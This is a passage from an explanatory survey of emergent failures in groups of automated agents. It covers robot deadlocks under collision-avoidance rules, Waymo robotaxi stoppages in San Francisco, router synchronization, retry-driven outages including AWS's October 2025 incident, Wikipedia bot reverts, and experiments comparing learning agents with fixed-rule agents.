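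A single robot trying to cross a crowd can get stuck too. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this "freezing robot" problem in 2010. *Frozone* (2020) defines it as a situation where the robot's collision-avoidance software calculates that every possible velocity might lead to a collision. The robot then halts or swings back and forth.

One cause is caution about where people will go. Suppose three people walk towards a robot in a corridor four metres wide. Each is half a metre wide and might drift half a metre to either side within a second. The software must therefore avoid a strip 1.5 metres wide for each person, and three strips cover the whole corridor.

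Better prediction would narrow the strips, but it would not solve the problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) summarises the argument that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everybody will walk. If the three people walk side by side with gaps too narrow for the robot, the planner finds no way through, even though they would probably move over as the robot approached. A planner that treats people as moving obstacles cannot take this into account, because it has no model of how they respond to the robot.

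### When the safety rule causes the jam

Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019) proved in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* that robots can deadlock when they use control barrier functions, a popular way of preventing collisions. These functions limit how a robot may move near others. The controller starts with the velocity that would take the robot to its goal and changes it as little as possible to keep a minimum distance. The closer two robots are, the more slowly they may approach each other.

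For two robots that drive straight at each other, a common form of the rule limits the speed v of each one to

v ≤ γ × (d² − D²) / (4d)

Here d is the distance between the robots, D is the minimum distance and γ is a constant that sets how late they brake. If D is one metre and γ is 1 per second, each robot's speed limit is 0.67 metres per second when they are three metres apart, 0.38 at two metres, 0.05 at 1.1 metres and zero at one metre.

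Both robots then stand still, although either could drive around the other. Each robot's controller picks the safe velocity closest to the one it started with, which was straight ahead. Standing still is closer to that velocity than driving sideways is, so the robot stands still.

Grover and colleagues describe a deadlock of this kind as a balance of forces, in which the pull towards each goal and the push of the safety rule cancel out. They proved that the set of deadlocked arrangements is never empty and lies on the boundary of the safe region. In *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022), they conclude that the robots stall just as they would otherwise break the safety rule, so the deadlock results from the controller enforcing safety as designed.

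If the two robots are slightly out of line, they will usually slide past each other. This is harder with more robots, because a robot with stationary neighbours ahead to its left and right cannot slide past either. Grover and colleagues showed that the difficulty of analysing deadlocks grows roughly exponentially with the number of robots. They also designed a method that each robot can run without a central controller, and proved that it resolves deadlocks and gets the robots to their goals. They simulated it with two and three robots and tested it on Khepera IVs, which are small wheeled laboratory robots.

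This result is stronger evidence than the simulated market crashes, because a proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. The controllers follow fixed mathematical rules and do not learn before or after the robots meet.

### What joint planning costs

One remedy is to plan for all the robots together, a task computer scientists call multi-agent path finding. Each robot has a start and a goal on a grid, and on every turn it either moves to a neighbouring square or waits. Two robots may not occupy the same square at the same time or swap squares in a single turn.

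Suppose a corridor has five squares, numbered 1 to 5, with a bay beside square 3. Robot A has to get from square 1 to square 5, and robot B from square 5 to square 1. If each plans alone, both choose the direct route and meet at square 3. A joint planner sends one robot into the bay while the other passes.

| Turn | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | Bay |
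| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 |

Robot A waits one turn so that B can reach the bay first. Neither A's wait nor B's move to the bay is part of that robot's own shortest plan, so two planners working separately, even perfect ones, would never produce them.

Joint planning is hard because there are so many possibilities. On a floor of 100 squares, one robot can be in 100 places, two robots can be in 9,900 arrangements, and ten robots can be in about 63 billion billion. Each robot has up to five options per turn, so ten robots have up to 9.8 million combinations of moves. Good planners examine only a small fraction of these possibilities. But finding the plan with the lowest total travel time is NP-hard, which means that every known method can become too slow to be practical on some maps.

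Planning takes less computation if the robots are given an order of priority. The planner finds a route for the first robot and enters it in a reservation table, which lists which robot will occupy each square on each turn. It then plans a route for each later robot around the existing reservations. With 100 squares and 50 turns, the planner has 5,000 combinations of place and time to consider for each robot, or only 50,000 for ten robots.

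But planning in order of priority can miss a solution that exists. If robot A goes first in the corridor, it reserves the direct route and reaches square 3 on turn 2. Robot B cannot get into the bay before then, so it has to retreat to the end of the corridor, where it occupies A's goal. Giving B priority fails in the same way. Both robots can reach their goals only if the first one follows a slightly worse plan, and nothing leads a planner that handles one robot at a time to choose such a plan.

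Many planners start by routing each robot separately, then revise the routes only where two robots conflict. This is fast on an open floor but slow on a crowded one, where there are many conflicts to resolve.

Reservations also work on roads. In 2004 Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone proposed a crossing without traffic lights, where each approaching car requests the space it needs at a particular time. A controller grants the request only if no other car has reserved any of that space for that time, and a car without a reservation stays outside the crossing. This removes one of the conditions for deadlock, because no car holds part of the crossing while waiting for the rest. The system requires every car to communicate with the controller, or some provision for those that can't.

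### More robots, less work

Crowding can reduce how much work a group of robots does, even without a complete deadlock. Suppose robots circulate on a one-way loop of 100 squares, and each moves forward on a turn if the next square was empty when the turn began. Up to 50 robots can spread out until all of them move on every turn. Beyond that, the number of empty squares limits how many robots can move, because each needs its own empty square to move into. With 75 robots, only 25 move per turn, the same number as if the loop held just 25 robots. With 100 robots, none can move because each is waiting for the one in front.

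Ralph Beckers, Owen Holland and Jean-Louis Deneubourg measured a similar effect with real robots in 1994. They had one to five robots push 81 scattered pucks into a single pile. The robots followed simple fixed rules and did not communicate or plan. Adding robots sped up the work until there were three, but four and five took longer than three. Robots met more often in larger groups, and avoiding each other took time. They also sometimes broke up piles that others had made, so obstruction was not the only cause of the slowdown.

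### Three robotaxis in a street

Waymo operates thousands of driverless taxis in American cities. On 6 December 2025, an onlooker in San Francisco filmed three of them standing still on a residential street. KGO-TV's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reports that two of the cars appeared to have hit each other. The third, coming from the other direction, seemed to have stopped when it detected them.

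The video shows the three cars blocking the street, and a second clip shows a Waymo employee at the scene. The claim that two of the cars touched and the explanation for why the third stopped are inferences from the images. The person who posted the video said the street was a dead end, so residents could not drive out.

The evidence doesn't establish that the cars were deadlocked, each waiting for another to move, as the word "standoff" suggests. If two cars had touched, they were right to stop, since drivers normally have to stop after a collision, and the third car would have been waiting for the road to clear. If they had not touched, a deadlock is more plausible. Only Waymo's records of what each car detected could settle the question.

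### The power cut of 20 December 2025

Two weeks later, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may also send a request for a person in a remote office to confirm that it can safely proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests arrived faster than people could answer them.

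According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator, the first traffic signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the cars began sending many more requests than usual, and some stood at dark intersections while they waited for a reply. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help, as the regulator defines such stops. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

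Several later reports mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA, the county's transport authority, gives a similar figure. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the area, so the average was about two stops per car. Waymo said in its filing that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

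Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 20 assistants are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can answer 40 a minute. They can keep up with 38 requests a minute, but if 50 arrive, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait seven and a half minutes. These numbers are invented, but Waymo told the city in March 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants for a national fleet of about 3,000 cars.

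Each car followed a cautious rule that works well when few cars need help at once. In that respect, what happened during the power cut fits the definition of an emergent failure. But one company designed the cars, wrote the rule and staffed the remote office, so it could plan for the whole fleet. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

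A car that stops in a traffic lane also may not have met a sensible specification. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith writes that he has argued for four years that the industry's engineering standard should set a minimum for what counts as a safe fallback. If stopping in an active lane falls below that minimum, each stopped car failed individually, and the fleet's failure was partly the sum of those failures.

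### Deadlock or backlog?

Most of the stops during the power cut were not strictly deadlocks, since the cars drove on once an assistant replied or traffic cleared. The cars held road space while they waited, which is one of Coffman's conditions for deadlock, but Waymo's account describes a queue rather than a circle of cars each waiting for the next to move.

Smith noticed in images from that evening that some cars were blocking others, and says he has experienced this himself. He points out that assistants may have to free particular cars before others, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. If three robotaxis in a line all request help and the assistants answer the last one first, it still cannot move. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, described the same pattern in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), saying that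 the rest "turn into paperweights" when the first car in a line does not know what to do.

Smith also speculated in his article that the cars might have stopped because the power cut disrupted the wireless network, because they rejected the assistants' advice, or because Waymo managed its queue of requests badly. Other experts also suspected a loss of phone service, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's later explanation supports an overloaded queue, and the company did not mention lost connections. This is the best available account, but it comes from the company whose conduct is at issue, and the city has no access to the detailed records of each stop.

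*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the phone with Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold.

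These records also show that the backlog was only part of the problem. Firefighters found a Waymo car blocking traffic near the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m., more than two hours before the surge in requests. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because the suspension did not remove cars already in the road. The transport agency warns that the effects of the stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

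### The gridlock of 4 July 2026

More than 100,000 people came to the north of San Francisco on 4 July 2026 to watch fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge. Traffic stood still for hours in and around the Presidio, a large park with few roads in and out. Waymo confirmed to KQED that some of its cars were caught in the jam (*SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown*, 2026). Many drove away once it cleared, but others ran out of charge while idling and had to be towed.

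A temporary jam can become permanent if cars run out of charge while they wait. A car with no charge cannot move when the road clears, so it blocks the cars behind it. This can happen even if every car has chosen a sensible route and no cars are waiting for one another in a circle.

Waymo declined to say how many cars had trouble. One witness told ABC7 San Francisco that he saw about 20 stuck cars (*July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026), and the caption to an onlooker's photograph on KQED's site lists more than 30. These counts come from different places and may overlap, so they can't be added to get a total.

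The cause is less certain than in December. Many people in the area reported losing phone service, and Koopman told ABC7 that a car without a connection cannot get help. He added that a few dozen assistants could not free a hundred cars at once. Both are possible explanations, but neither he nor Waymo said that either was the cause. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that the manual overrides meant for emergency workers had reportedly not worked properly.

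It is also unclear how much of the gridlock the robotaxis caused. Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, reports that Uber argued in a letter that a few obstructions can affect a whole network when there are few ways in or out. The argument is sound, and a line of stalled Waymo cars did block a road leading to a main roundabout. But Uber competes with Waymo, and its data showed only that its own drivers were moving slowly. The president of the city's Board of Supervisors, who wants to keep robotaxis away from big events, called the stalled cars just one part of a "stew of bad things". The city's streets director said the transport system could not handle so many people.

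### Trained in advance, frozen on the road

The software in Waymo's cars includes neural networks that the company trained on driving data, for example to recognise objects and predict how other road users will move, so the cars are not purely fixed-rule agents. These networks do not change while a car drives. Waymo changes its cars' behaviour by sending new software to the fleet, so their policies are frozen during an incident in the sense used here. The three incidents therefore show that robotaxis can block a street even when they do not learn as they interact, but not that they would do so without any earlier training. The proof by Grover and colleagues shows that simpler robots can block one another without any learning.

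Training may have contributed to the December backlog, but Waymo has not published enough detail to tell. Uncertainty in a trained network's output about whether a signal was dark, or whether cross traffic would stop, could have triggered a request for help. But people chose how a car should respond to that uncertainty. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was new and had not yet adapted them to a larger fleet. Cars with entirely hand-written software would have formed the same queue if they had sent requests as often and waited for the answers.

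Waymo's main remedy after the power cut was to let staff alert the whole fleet to a regional outage, which does not require the cars to learn from the event. Chinmay Jain, a product manager at the company, explained the change in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). A car that reaches a dark signal in the marked area no longer needs to send staff a request.

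## How do timers, retries and conflicting edits make software fail together?

A single power cut made many Waymo cars ask for help at about the same time, which overwhelmed their remote assistants. Programs on a network can also start acting in unison without an outside trigger.

### How separate timers fall into step

Routers pass data from one part of a network to another. At fixed intervals, many of them send each other lists of the destinations they can reach. In 1988 Sally Floyd and Van Jacobson noticed that the routers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, which each sent a message every 120 seconds, were all sending at the same moment within hours of a restart. Engineers had assumed that these messages would spread out evenly, because every router has its own timer.

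*The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* (Floyd and Jacobson, 1994) explains how routers can come to send their periodic messages at the same time. When a router's timer runs out, the router prepares and sends its message. If another router's message arrives in the meantime, the first router processes that message too before restarting its timer.

Suppose each message takes 0.11 seconds to handle, and router B's timer runs out 0.05 seconds after router A's. At that point, B is busy with A's message, and A is busy with its own. Each has two messages to handle in total, so both finish 0.22 seconds after A's timer ran out and restart their timers together. In the next round they will send at nearly the same time again.

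Ten synchronized routers need 1.1 seconds to handle all their messages, so they restart their timers about a second later than a lone router would. The cluster therefore falls about a second further behind the other routers each round, and they join it when it reaches their place in the cycle. At that rate, it would drift through a full two-minute cycle in four or five hours.

Small random variations in the timers work against this. A router escapes from a cluster if its timer runs out early enough for it to finish before any other member's message arrives. If handling a message takes w seconds and each timer varies by up to r seconds either way, the chance that a cluster of n routers loses its earliest member in a given round is about

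(1 − w / 2r)ⁿ

With w at 0.11 seconds, the formula gives these chances.

| Routers in the cluster | Timers vary by 0.1 seconds | Timers vary by 1.1 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 90% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.00001% | 36% |

With little variation, small clusters break up easily but large ones almost never do. Large clusters also fall back faster, so they meet more routers. Once a cluster passes a certain size, it usually absorbs the whole network, so the change is abrupt. In one simulation of 20 routers with a variation of 0.1 seconds, all were in step after about a day. In another run with the same settings, clusters of up to five formed but kept breaking up.

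Adding a single router can take a network from almost never synchronized to almost always synchronized. Floyd and Jacobson calculated that this happens at about 22 routers when the timer variation is 0.3 seconds, but they warn that their calculation is better for explaining the threshold than for predicting it.

"The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages" recommends preventing routers from sending updates at the same time by varying each timer randomly, with a variation at least ten times as long as a router takes to process an update. A simpler rule is to choose each wait at random between half and one and a half times the normal interval. The paper also considers restarting the timer as soon as it expires, even if the router is busy. Routers would then no longer cause each other to synchronize, but any that started together after a power cut would stay synchronized.

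Floyd and Jacobson found that test messages from Berkeley to MIT disappeared every 90 seconds because routers on the way stopped forwarding data while they processed updates. Nobody established whether those updates were synchronized, and Floyd and Jacobson had no direct evidence that synchronized routers had caused problems on the internet. Charapko (2024) describes a case of clearer harm, in which every active copy of an application ran a demanding daily task at the same time and the database stopped working. The copies shared a schedule, so they did not have to influence each other to run the task at the same time.

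### Retries that outlast the original fault

A program that gets no answer within a set time usually sends its request again. This makes sense for each program on its own. If one request in 100 is lost at random, a single retry reduces failures to one in 10,000. But if the answer is late because the server is overloaded, the retry adds to the load.

In October 1986, the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and UC Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Computers were resending data that was only delayed, so the network filled up with copies. Jacobson's remedy, published in 1988, made senders slow down when data went missing and speed up again gradually. As a side effect, connections that shared a bottleneck began to speed up and slow down in unison.

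A sender that adjusts its rate in this way is a simple learning agent, like the hill climbers in IBM's pricing simulations. The senders of 1986 did not adjust their rates to congestion, and adding this simple form of learning was part of the solution.

A hypothetical example shows why the overload can last. A server handles 1,000 requests a second in order of arrival, and people send 700 a second. Their programs wait two seconds for an answer and then retry once. The server gets no signal when a program stops waiting, so it also processes the requests that have timed out.

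Now a background task cuts the server's capacity to 600 requests a second, and the queue grows by 100 a second. If the task ends after 13 seconds, 1,300 requests are waiting. Back at full speed, the server answers them all in time and clears the queue in under five seconds.

If the task lasts 20 seconds, the wait passes two seconds and programs start to retry. The server then receives 1,400 requests a second, and by the time the task ends about 6,200 are waiting. Even at full speed, a new request now waits more than six seconds, so every answer arrives too late to be useful and every request leads to a retry. The queue keeps growing by 400 requests a second even though the task has ended.

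In *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, Bronson and colleagues (2021) introduced a general framework for failures like this, which they call metastable. A temporary trigger overloads the system, and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. They regard the loop, rather than the trigger, as the root cause. Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because the problem was already well known in control engineering, health care and other fields.

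Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give a formula for how much demand a system can take without this risk. If overload can multiply the work by at most m, the system always recovers once the trigger ends, provided that

normal demand < normal capacity / m

With up to k retries per request, m is k + 1. For the server above, the safe demand is as follows.

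| Retries allowed | Safe demand (requests per second) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 500 |
| 2 | 333 |
| 4 | 200 |
| No limit | none |

Above the safe level, recovery depends on how severe the trigger is and how long it lasts. Companies often accept this risk because leaving most of a server's capacity unused is expensive.

Huang and colleagues tested this on a real database with three copies of its data. Client programs sent about 6,200 requests a second, waited three seconds for each answer and retried up to four times. The researchers then briefly took away most of the main server's processing power.

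| Processing power removed | Duration | Requests per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Stayed overloaded |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovered |

In the run that failed, the clients' attempts rose to about 20,000 a second while successful requests fell by about 90%. The clients followed the same fixed retry rule in all four runs, so neither learning nor a change of rule can explain the difference.

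The researchers also searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 failures at 11 organisations that appeared to be metastable. Retries sustained more than half of them. One outage at IBM lasted over three days. The reports often left out details, so the researchers had to judge which failures qualified. Companies also rarely publish reports on minor incidents. The study is therefore good evidence that retry overload causes serious outages, but it cannot be used to estimate what share of all failures retry overload causes.

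### Spreading retries out and limiting them

A common precaution is randomised exponential backoff, in which a program doubles its maximum waiting time after each failed attempt and retries at a random moment within that time. Suppose 1,000 programs lose contact with a server at once. If they all wait exactly four seconds, their requests arrive together, but if each picks a random moment in those four seconds, about 250 arrive per second. Randomness spreads out the requests, as it does with the routers' timers.

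Google's cloud service had an outage on 12 June 2025. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that Service Control, a program that checks incoming requests, did not have suitable randomised backoff. As its tasks restarted, they overloaded the infrastructure they relied on.

Backoff delays retries but does not necessarily reduce their number. If 700 new requests arrive every second and programs send each one twice, the average load is 1,400 requests per second, however long the programs wait before retrying. The wait helps only if the server can catch up before the retries arrive.

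A retry limit reduces the load itself. If the programs could make only one retry for every ten new requests, the load could never exceed 770 requests a second, and the server would clear its queue of 6,200 in under half a minute. But some requests would fail when another attempt would have succeeded. Limits multiply when programs call one another in a chain. If three programs in a row each make up to three attempts, the server at the end can receive 27 copies of one request.

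### Amazon's outage of October 2025

A large outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began when two programs updated the same record. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), one program regularly draws up a new list of network addresses where other programs can find DynamoDB, a database that many AWS services need. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently put these lists into effect, so that updates continue if one copy fails. Before it starts applying a list, each copy checks that the list is newer than the one in use.

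Late on 19 October, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. After it made its check, another Enactor installed a much newer list and began to delete old ones. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new list with its old one, which the second Enactor promptly deleted. This left the database with no addresses and blocked further automatic updates. Staff had to repair the record by hand and finished at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time.

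A single Enactor running alone could not have failed in this way, because nothing would have installed a newer list between its check and its update. The latent defect that AWS describes as the cause was a design fault in how the copies interacted, so the incident fits the definition of an emergent failure.

The outage continued after the database was repaired. Another AWS system keeps a lease, a record that it has to renew regularly, for each physical server it manages. Many leases had expired while the database was unreachable, and the system tried to renew them all. There were so many that the attempts timed out before they finished, and the system put them back in the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". At 4:14 a.m. engineers began to limit incoming work and restart machines to empty the queues. Every server had a lease again by 5:28 a.m., three hours after the database was repaired.

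The backlog then led to another feedback loop. New virtual servers came into service before their network settings arrived, so automatic health checks failed on equipment that was working properly. The checking system took this equipment out of service, then put it back when the next check succeeded. This extra work overloaded the system, and the delays led it to remove more capacity, until engineers turned off the automatic removals at 9:36 a.m.

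The account comes from AWS itself, but it is detailed and does the company little credit. Nothing in it involves a program that learns.

### Wikipedia's bots

The slow Enactor caused damage with a single overwrite. Wikipedia's bots, which are programs that volunteers run to do jobs such as repairing links and correcting formatting, have undone each other's edits many thousands of times with much less effect.

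In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2017), Milena Tsvetkova and colleagues counted reverts (edits that undo an earlier edit) over Wikipedia's first ten years. On the English edition, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human editor reverted other people three times. Taha Yasseri, one of the researchers, writes in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor* that this surprised them because the bots were not competing and were all supposed to improve the encyclopedia. News reports soon described the reverts as a war between bots.

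The comparison with people is misleading, partly because each bot makes far more edits. More importantly, a revert is not always a disagreement. Suppose the page "Autos" forwards readers to an article called "Cars". Editors rename the article "Automobiles", and a bot updates "Autos" to match. A month later the editors change the name back, and another bot updates "Autos" again. The page is now identical to its earlier version, so the second bot's edit looks like a revert of the first's, even though both bots worked correctly and readers reached the right article each time.

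Geiger and Halfaker (2017) repeated the study in *Operationalizing conflict and cooperation between automated software agents in Wikipedia* and looked at what the edits were for. They sorted reverts by their edit summaries, the short notes that accompany each change, and interpreted them in light of how Wikipedia's editors work. They concluded that the great majority of the reverts were routine maintenance. GroupLens' *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?* adds that some routine tasks require bots to revert each other.

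This reanalysis is more convincing than the original interpretation because a count of reverts doesn't show why they were made. It does not rule out real conflicts, and a later review, republished as HackerNoon's *The Role of Bots in Enhancing Wikipedia's Cooperation and Stability*, says that some reverts between bots reflect disagreements between their human owners. Two bots with opposite spelling rules could change the same word back and forth for years.

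Even that would be a collective failure under some specifications for the group but not others. The bots in the "Autos" example fail a requirement that no bot ever undo another's work, but they meet a requirement that readers reach the right article. The second requirement is closer to an encyclopedia's purpose, and counting reverts cannot show whether the bots meet it.

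## What happens when learning agents are swapped for fixed ones?

Most of the programs in the failures described so far did not learn. Those cases show that groups can fail without learning, but not whether learning agents would have done better or worse. A substitution test addresses this by running both kinds of agent in the same environment. IBM's pricing simulations came close to such a test, as did the routing model in which a fixed rule could reproduce the chaotic behavior of the learning agents.

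### Two robots and a doorway

Altmann and colleagues built two small grid worlds to compare planners with trained neural networks. Two agents share each grid and move one square per step. An agent loses one point for every step and gains 50 for every target it reaches. In the first world, the targets are coins along a quarter circle, and the agents should collect them all in as few steps as possible. In the second, each agent has to reach a flag in the other agent's room, and a single doorway connects the rooms.

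The planners had a full map and computed a short route through the targets. The networks learned from rewards, and each observed only its own position and that of the nearest target. Neither kind of agent took the other into account. The researchers trained the networks separately and tested them together, as might happen when a factory buys robots from different suppliers.

In the coin world, the left agent starts equally far from a coin at the top left and one at the bottom right. If it heads for the bottom right, the other agent gets there first and moves on to the next coin. The left agent then heads for that coin too, and this repeats along the arc of coins, so the left agent never collects one. In an example with five coins, the other agent collected all of them in 20 steps. Altmann and colleagues also placed between 2 and 12 coins at random in 20 layouts, and planners and networks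 both showed this chasing in 15 of them.

In the doorway world, the two agents start equally far from the door, arrive at the same time and block each other. Both the planners and the networks stayed stuck until the program stopped after 30 steps.

The researchers fixed both failures without replacing the planning method or the learning algorithm. For the planners, they broke the ties by penalizing steps on some squares more than on others. For the networks, they changed the observation. In the coin world, a target now counted as further away if the other agent was in the path to it. In the doorway world, one network first received an extra target in a corner, which delayed it by two steps.

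The repairs in the coin world saved at least four steps on average. In the doorway world, all agents now reached their flags, with the planners taking an average of 16.8 steps and the networks 13. The two kinds of agent received different repairs, so this gap does not show that networks are better in the doorway world.

### What the grid worlds leave open

Both failures also occurred with the planners, which do not learn, so neither failure requires training. It remains unclear whether learning agents would normally fail in these worlds, because the networks had little opportunity to learn any other behavior.

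The networks never trained together, so none of them encountered a blocked doorway during training. An agent that reaches its flag in 13 steps earns 37 points, while one that is stuck for 30 steps loses 30, so two networks trained together would have had a strong incentive to avoid the jam. They might have managed it without seeing each other if one had learned to take a slightly longer path.

The chasing came largely from the network's hand-written observation, which included only the nearest coin. A network that sees only that coin can hardly learn to leave it to another agent, so it ended up with roughly the same greedy rule as the planner. Altmann and colleagues also trace the chasing to this way of selecting targets.

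The networks also always took the action with the highest probability. If they had chosen at random according to those probabilities, one might eventually have stepped aside, like the coin-tossing robots in a corridor.

The results leave out training runs that did not converge, which were one in ten in the coin world and four in ten in the doorway world. Excluding them makes sense in a study of emergent failure, but a company choosing between a planner and a network would want to count them.

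The experiment therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that separately designed agents can block each other, whether their policies come from planning or training. It doesn't show that jointly trained agents would fail.

### Seven language models and one resource

The agents in Johnson's (2026) capacity experiment, reported in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, do adapt while they interact. Seven language models repeatedly decide whether to use a shared resource, such as a set of charging points. The resource can serve C of them at once, and the system is overloaded when more try to use it. Johnson chose old, small models, with 124 to 410 million parameters, to represent software that runs on a device without an internet connection.

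Each model sees a list of how many agents tried in recent rounds, and predicts the next number. The experiment's software adds up the probabilities that the model gives to every number from 0 to C. The sum, q, is the model's estimate of the chance that demand will fit. The agent then tries to use the resource with probability

p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

Here p is the agent's disposition, a number between 0 and 1. If q is 70%, an agent with p = 1 follows the forecast and tries 70% of the time. An agent with p = 0 does the opposite and tries 30% of the time, and one with p = 0.5 always tries half the time.

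If demand fits within capacity, the agents that tried gain a point and the others lose one. If the system is overloaded, the agents that held back gain the point instead. The language models' weights never change. "Reinforcement learning" in this experiment means that an agent adjusts p in small random steps, which is enough to count as learning here.

Johnson switched on three features in turn.

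| Level | Language models | Agents adjust p | Agents form groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | No | No |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No |
| 3 | Diverse | No | No |
| 4 | Diverse | Yes | No |
| 5 | Diverse | Yes | Yes |

He calculated the results for levels 1 and 2 mathematically. For the other levels, he ran 500 rounds from each of 20 random starting points.

When capacity was scarce, level 1 had the fewest overloads and level 2 had the most. With room for only one agent, level 5 was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. When capacity was plentiful, levels 4 and 5 did best and were almost never overloaded. The order reversed where capacity was about half the number of agents (C/N ≈ 0.5).

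The effect of forming groups also depended on capacity. In a version with 15 agents, groups lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when C/N was 0.40 and raised it by 8.9 points when C/N was 0.67. Johnson explains that seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three, plus one loner. This prevents all seven from using the resource at once, but keeps demand at around three or four even when there is room for more.

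Some agents did well while the system failed. At a capacity of one, the level 5 agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of rounds, mostly by not using the resource, because only agents that hold back can win an overloaded round.

### An unequal comparison

Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging points should run identical, cheap software in all of them. The conclusion rests on level 1, whose agents do not use a language model's forecast. Each tries with probability C/N, which requires the capacity C and the number of agents N. The adaptive agents have neither number, although the experiment's software uses C to turn their forecasts into probabilities.

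The table shows how much this knowledge helps by comparing seven agents that try with probability C/N to seven that lack it and try half the time. The figures are the calculated share of rounds in which more than C agents try.

| Capacity C | Try with probability C/7 | Try half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

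None of the agents in this table learn, yet their order reverses between capacities of three and four, as in Johnson's experiment. At a capacity of one, the uninformed coin flips do slightly worse than level 5. So adaptive agents may do poorly under scarcity mostly because they lack information.

The overload rate also makes their results under plentiful capacity look better than they are, because it doesn't count unused places. Agents that try half the time rarely overload a resource with room for six, but they leave 2.5 places unused on average.

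The step from level 3 to level 4 isolates learning better than the step from level 1 to level 2, because both sides use the same diverse models and decision method. Overloads under scarcity rose at this step, but the agents' starting dispositions also changed. All level 3 agents have p = 1, while level 4 agents start at values spread evenly from 0 to 1. A fairer control would give agents the level 4 starting values and keep those values fixed. The step from level 4 to level 5 is the cleanest comparison, because both sides have the same random starting points, but it isolates group formation rather than learning.

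### The El Farol bar

Johnson's experiment belongs to a line of research that began with *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994), which imagined 100 people who each decide every week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 come. They cannot consult each other and know only how many people came in past weeks. A forecast that everyone shares cannot be right. For example, if they all expect a quiet evening, they all go and the bar is packed.

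Arthur gave each simulated person several forecasting rules. One rule predicted the same attendance as last week, another the average of the last four weeks, and another always predicted 67. Each person acted on whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. The rules stayed fixed, but feedback changed their scores, which determined what people did, so these are simple learning agents.

Average attendance always converged to 60, although the individuals who went kept changing. Zambrano (2004) later showed mathematically that attendance comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium in which people choose at random with suitable probabilities.

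If Arthur's learners are replaced with agents who each go with a probability of 60%, average attendance is again 60, and in most weeks it is within five of that. If the agents instead all expect last week's attendance to repeat, a week with 35 people is followed by one with 100, then one with none, then 100 again, and so on. A single fixed rule is therefore a poor control, because a comparison with the first rule would suggest that learning makes no difference to average attendance, while a comparison with the second would suggest that learning prevents these swings.

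### The minority game

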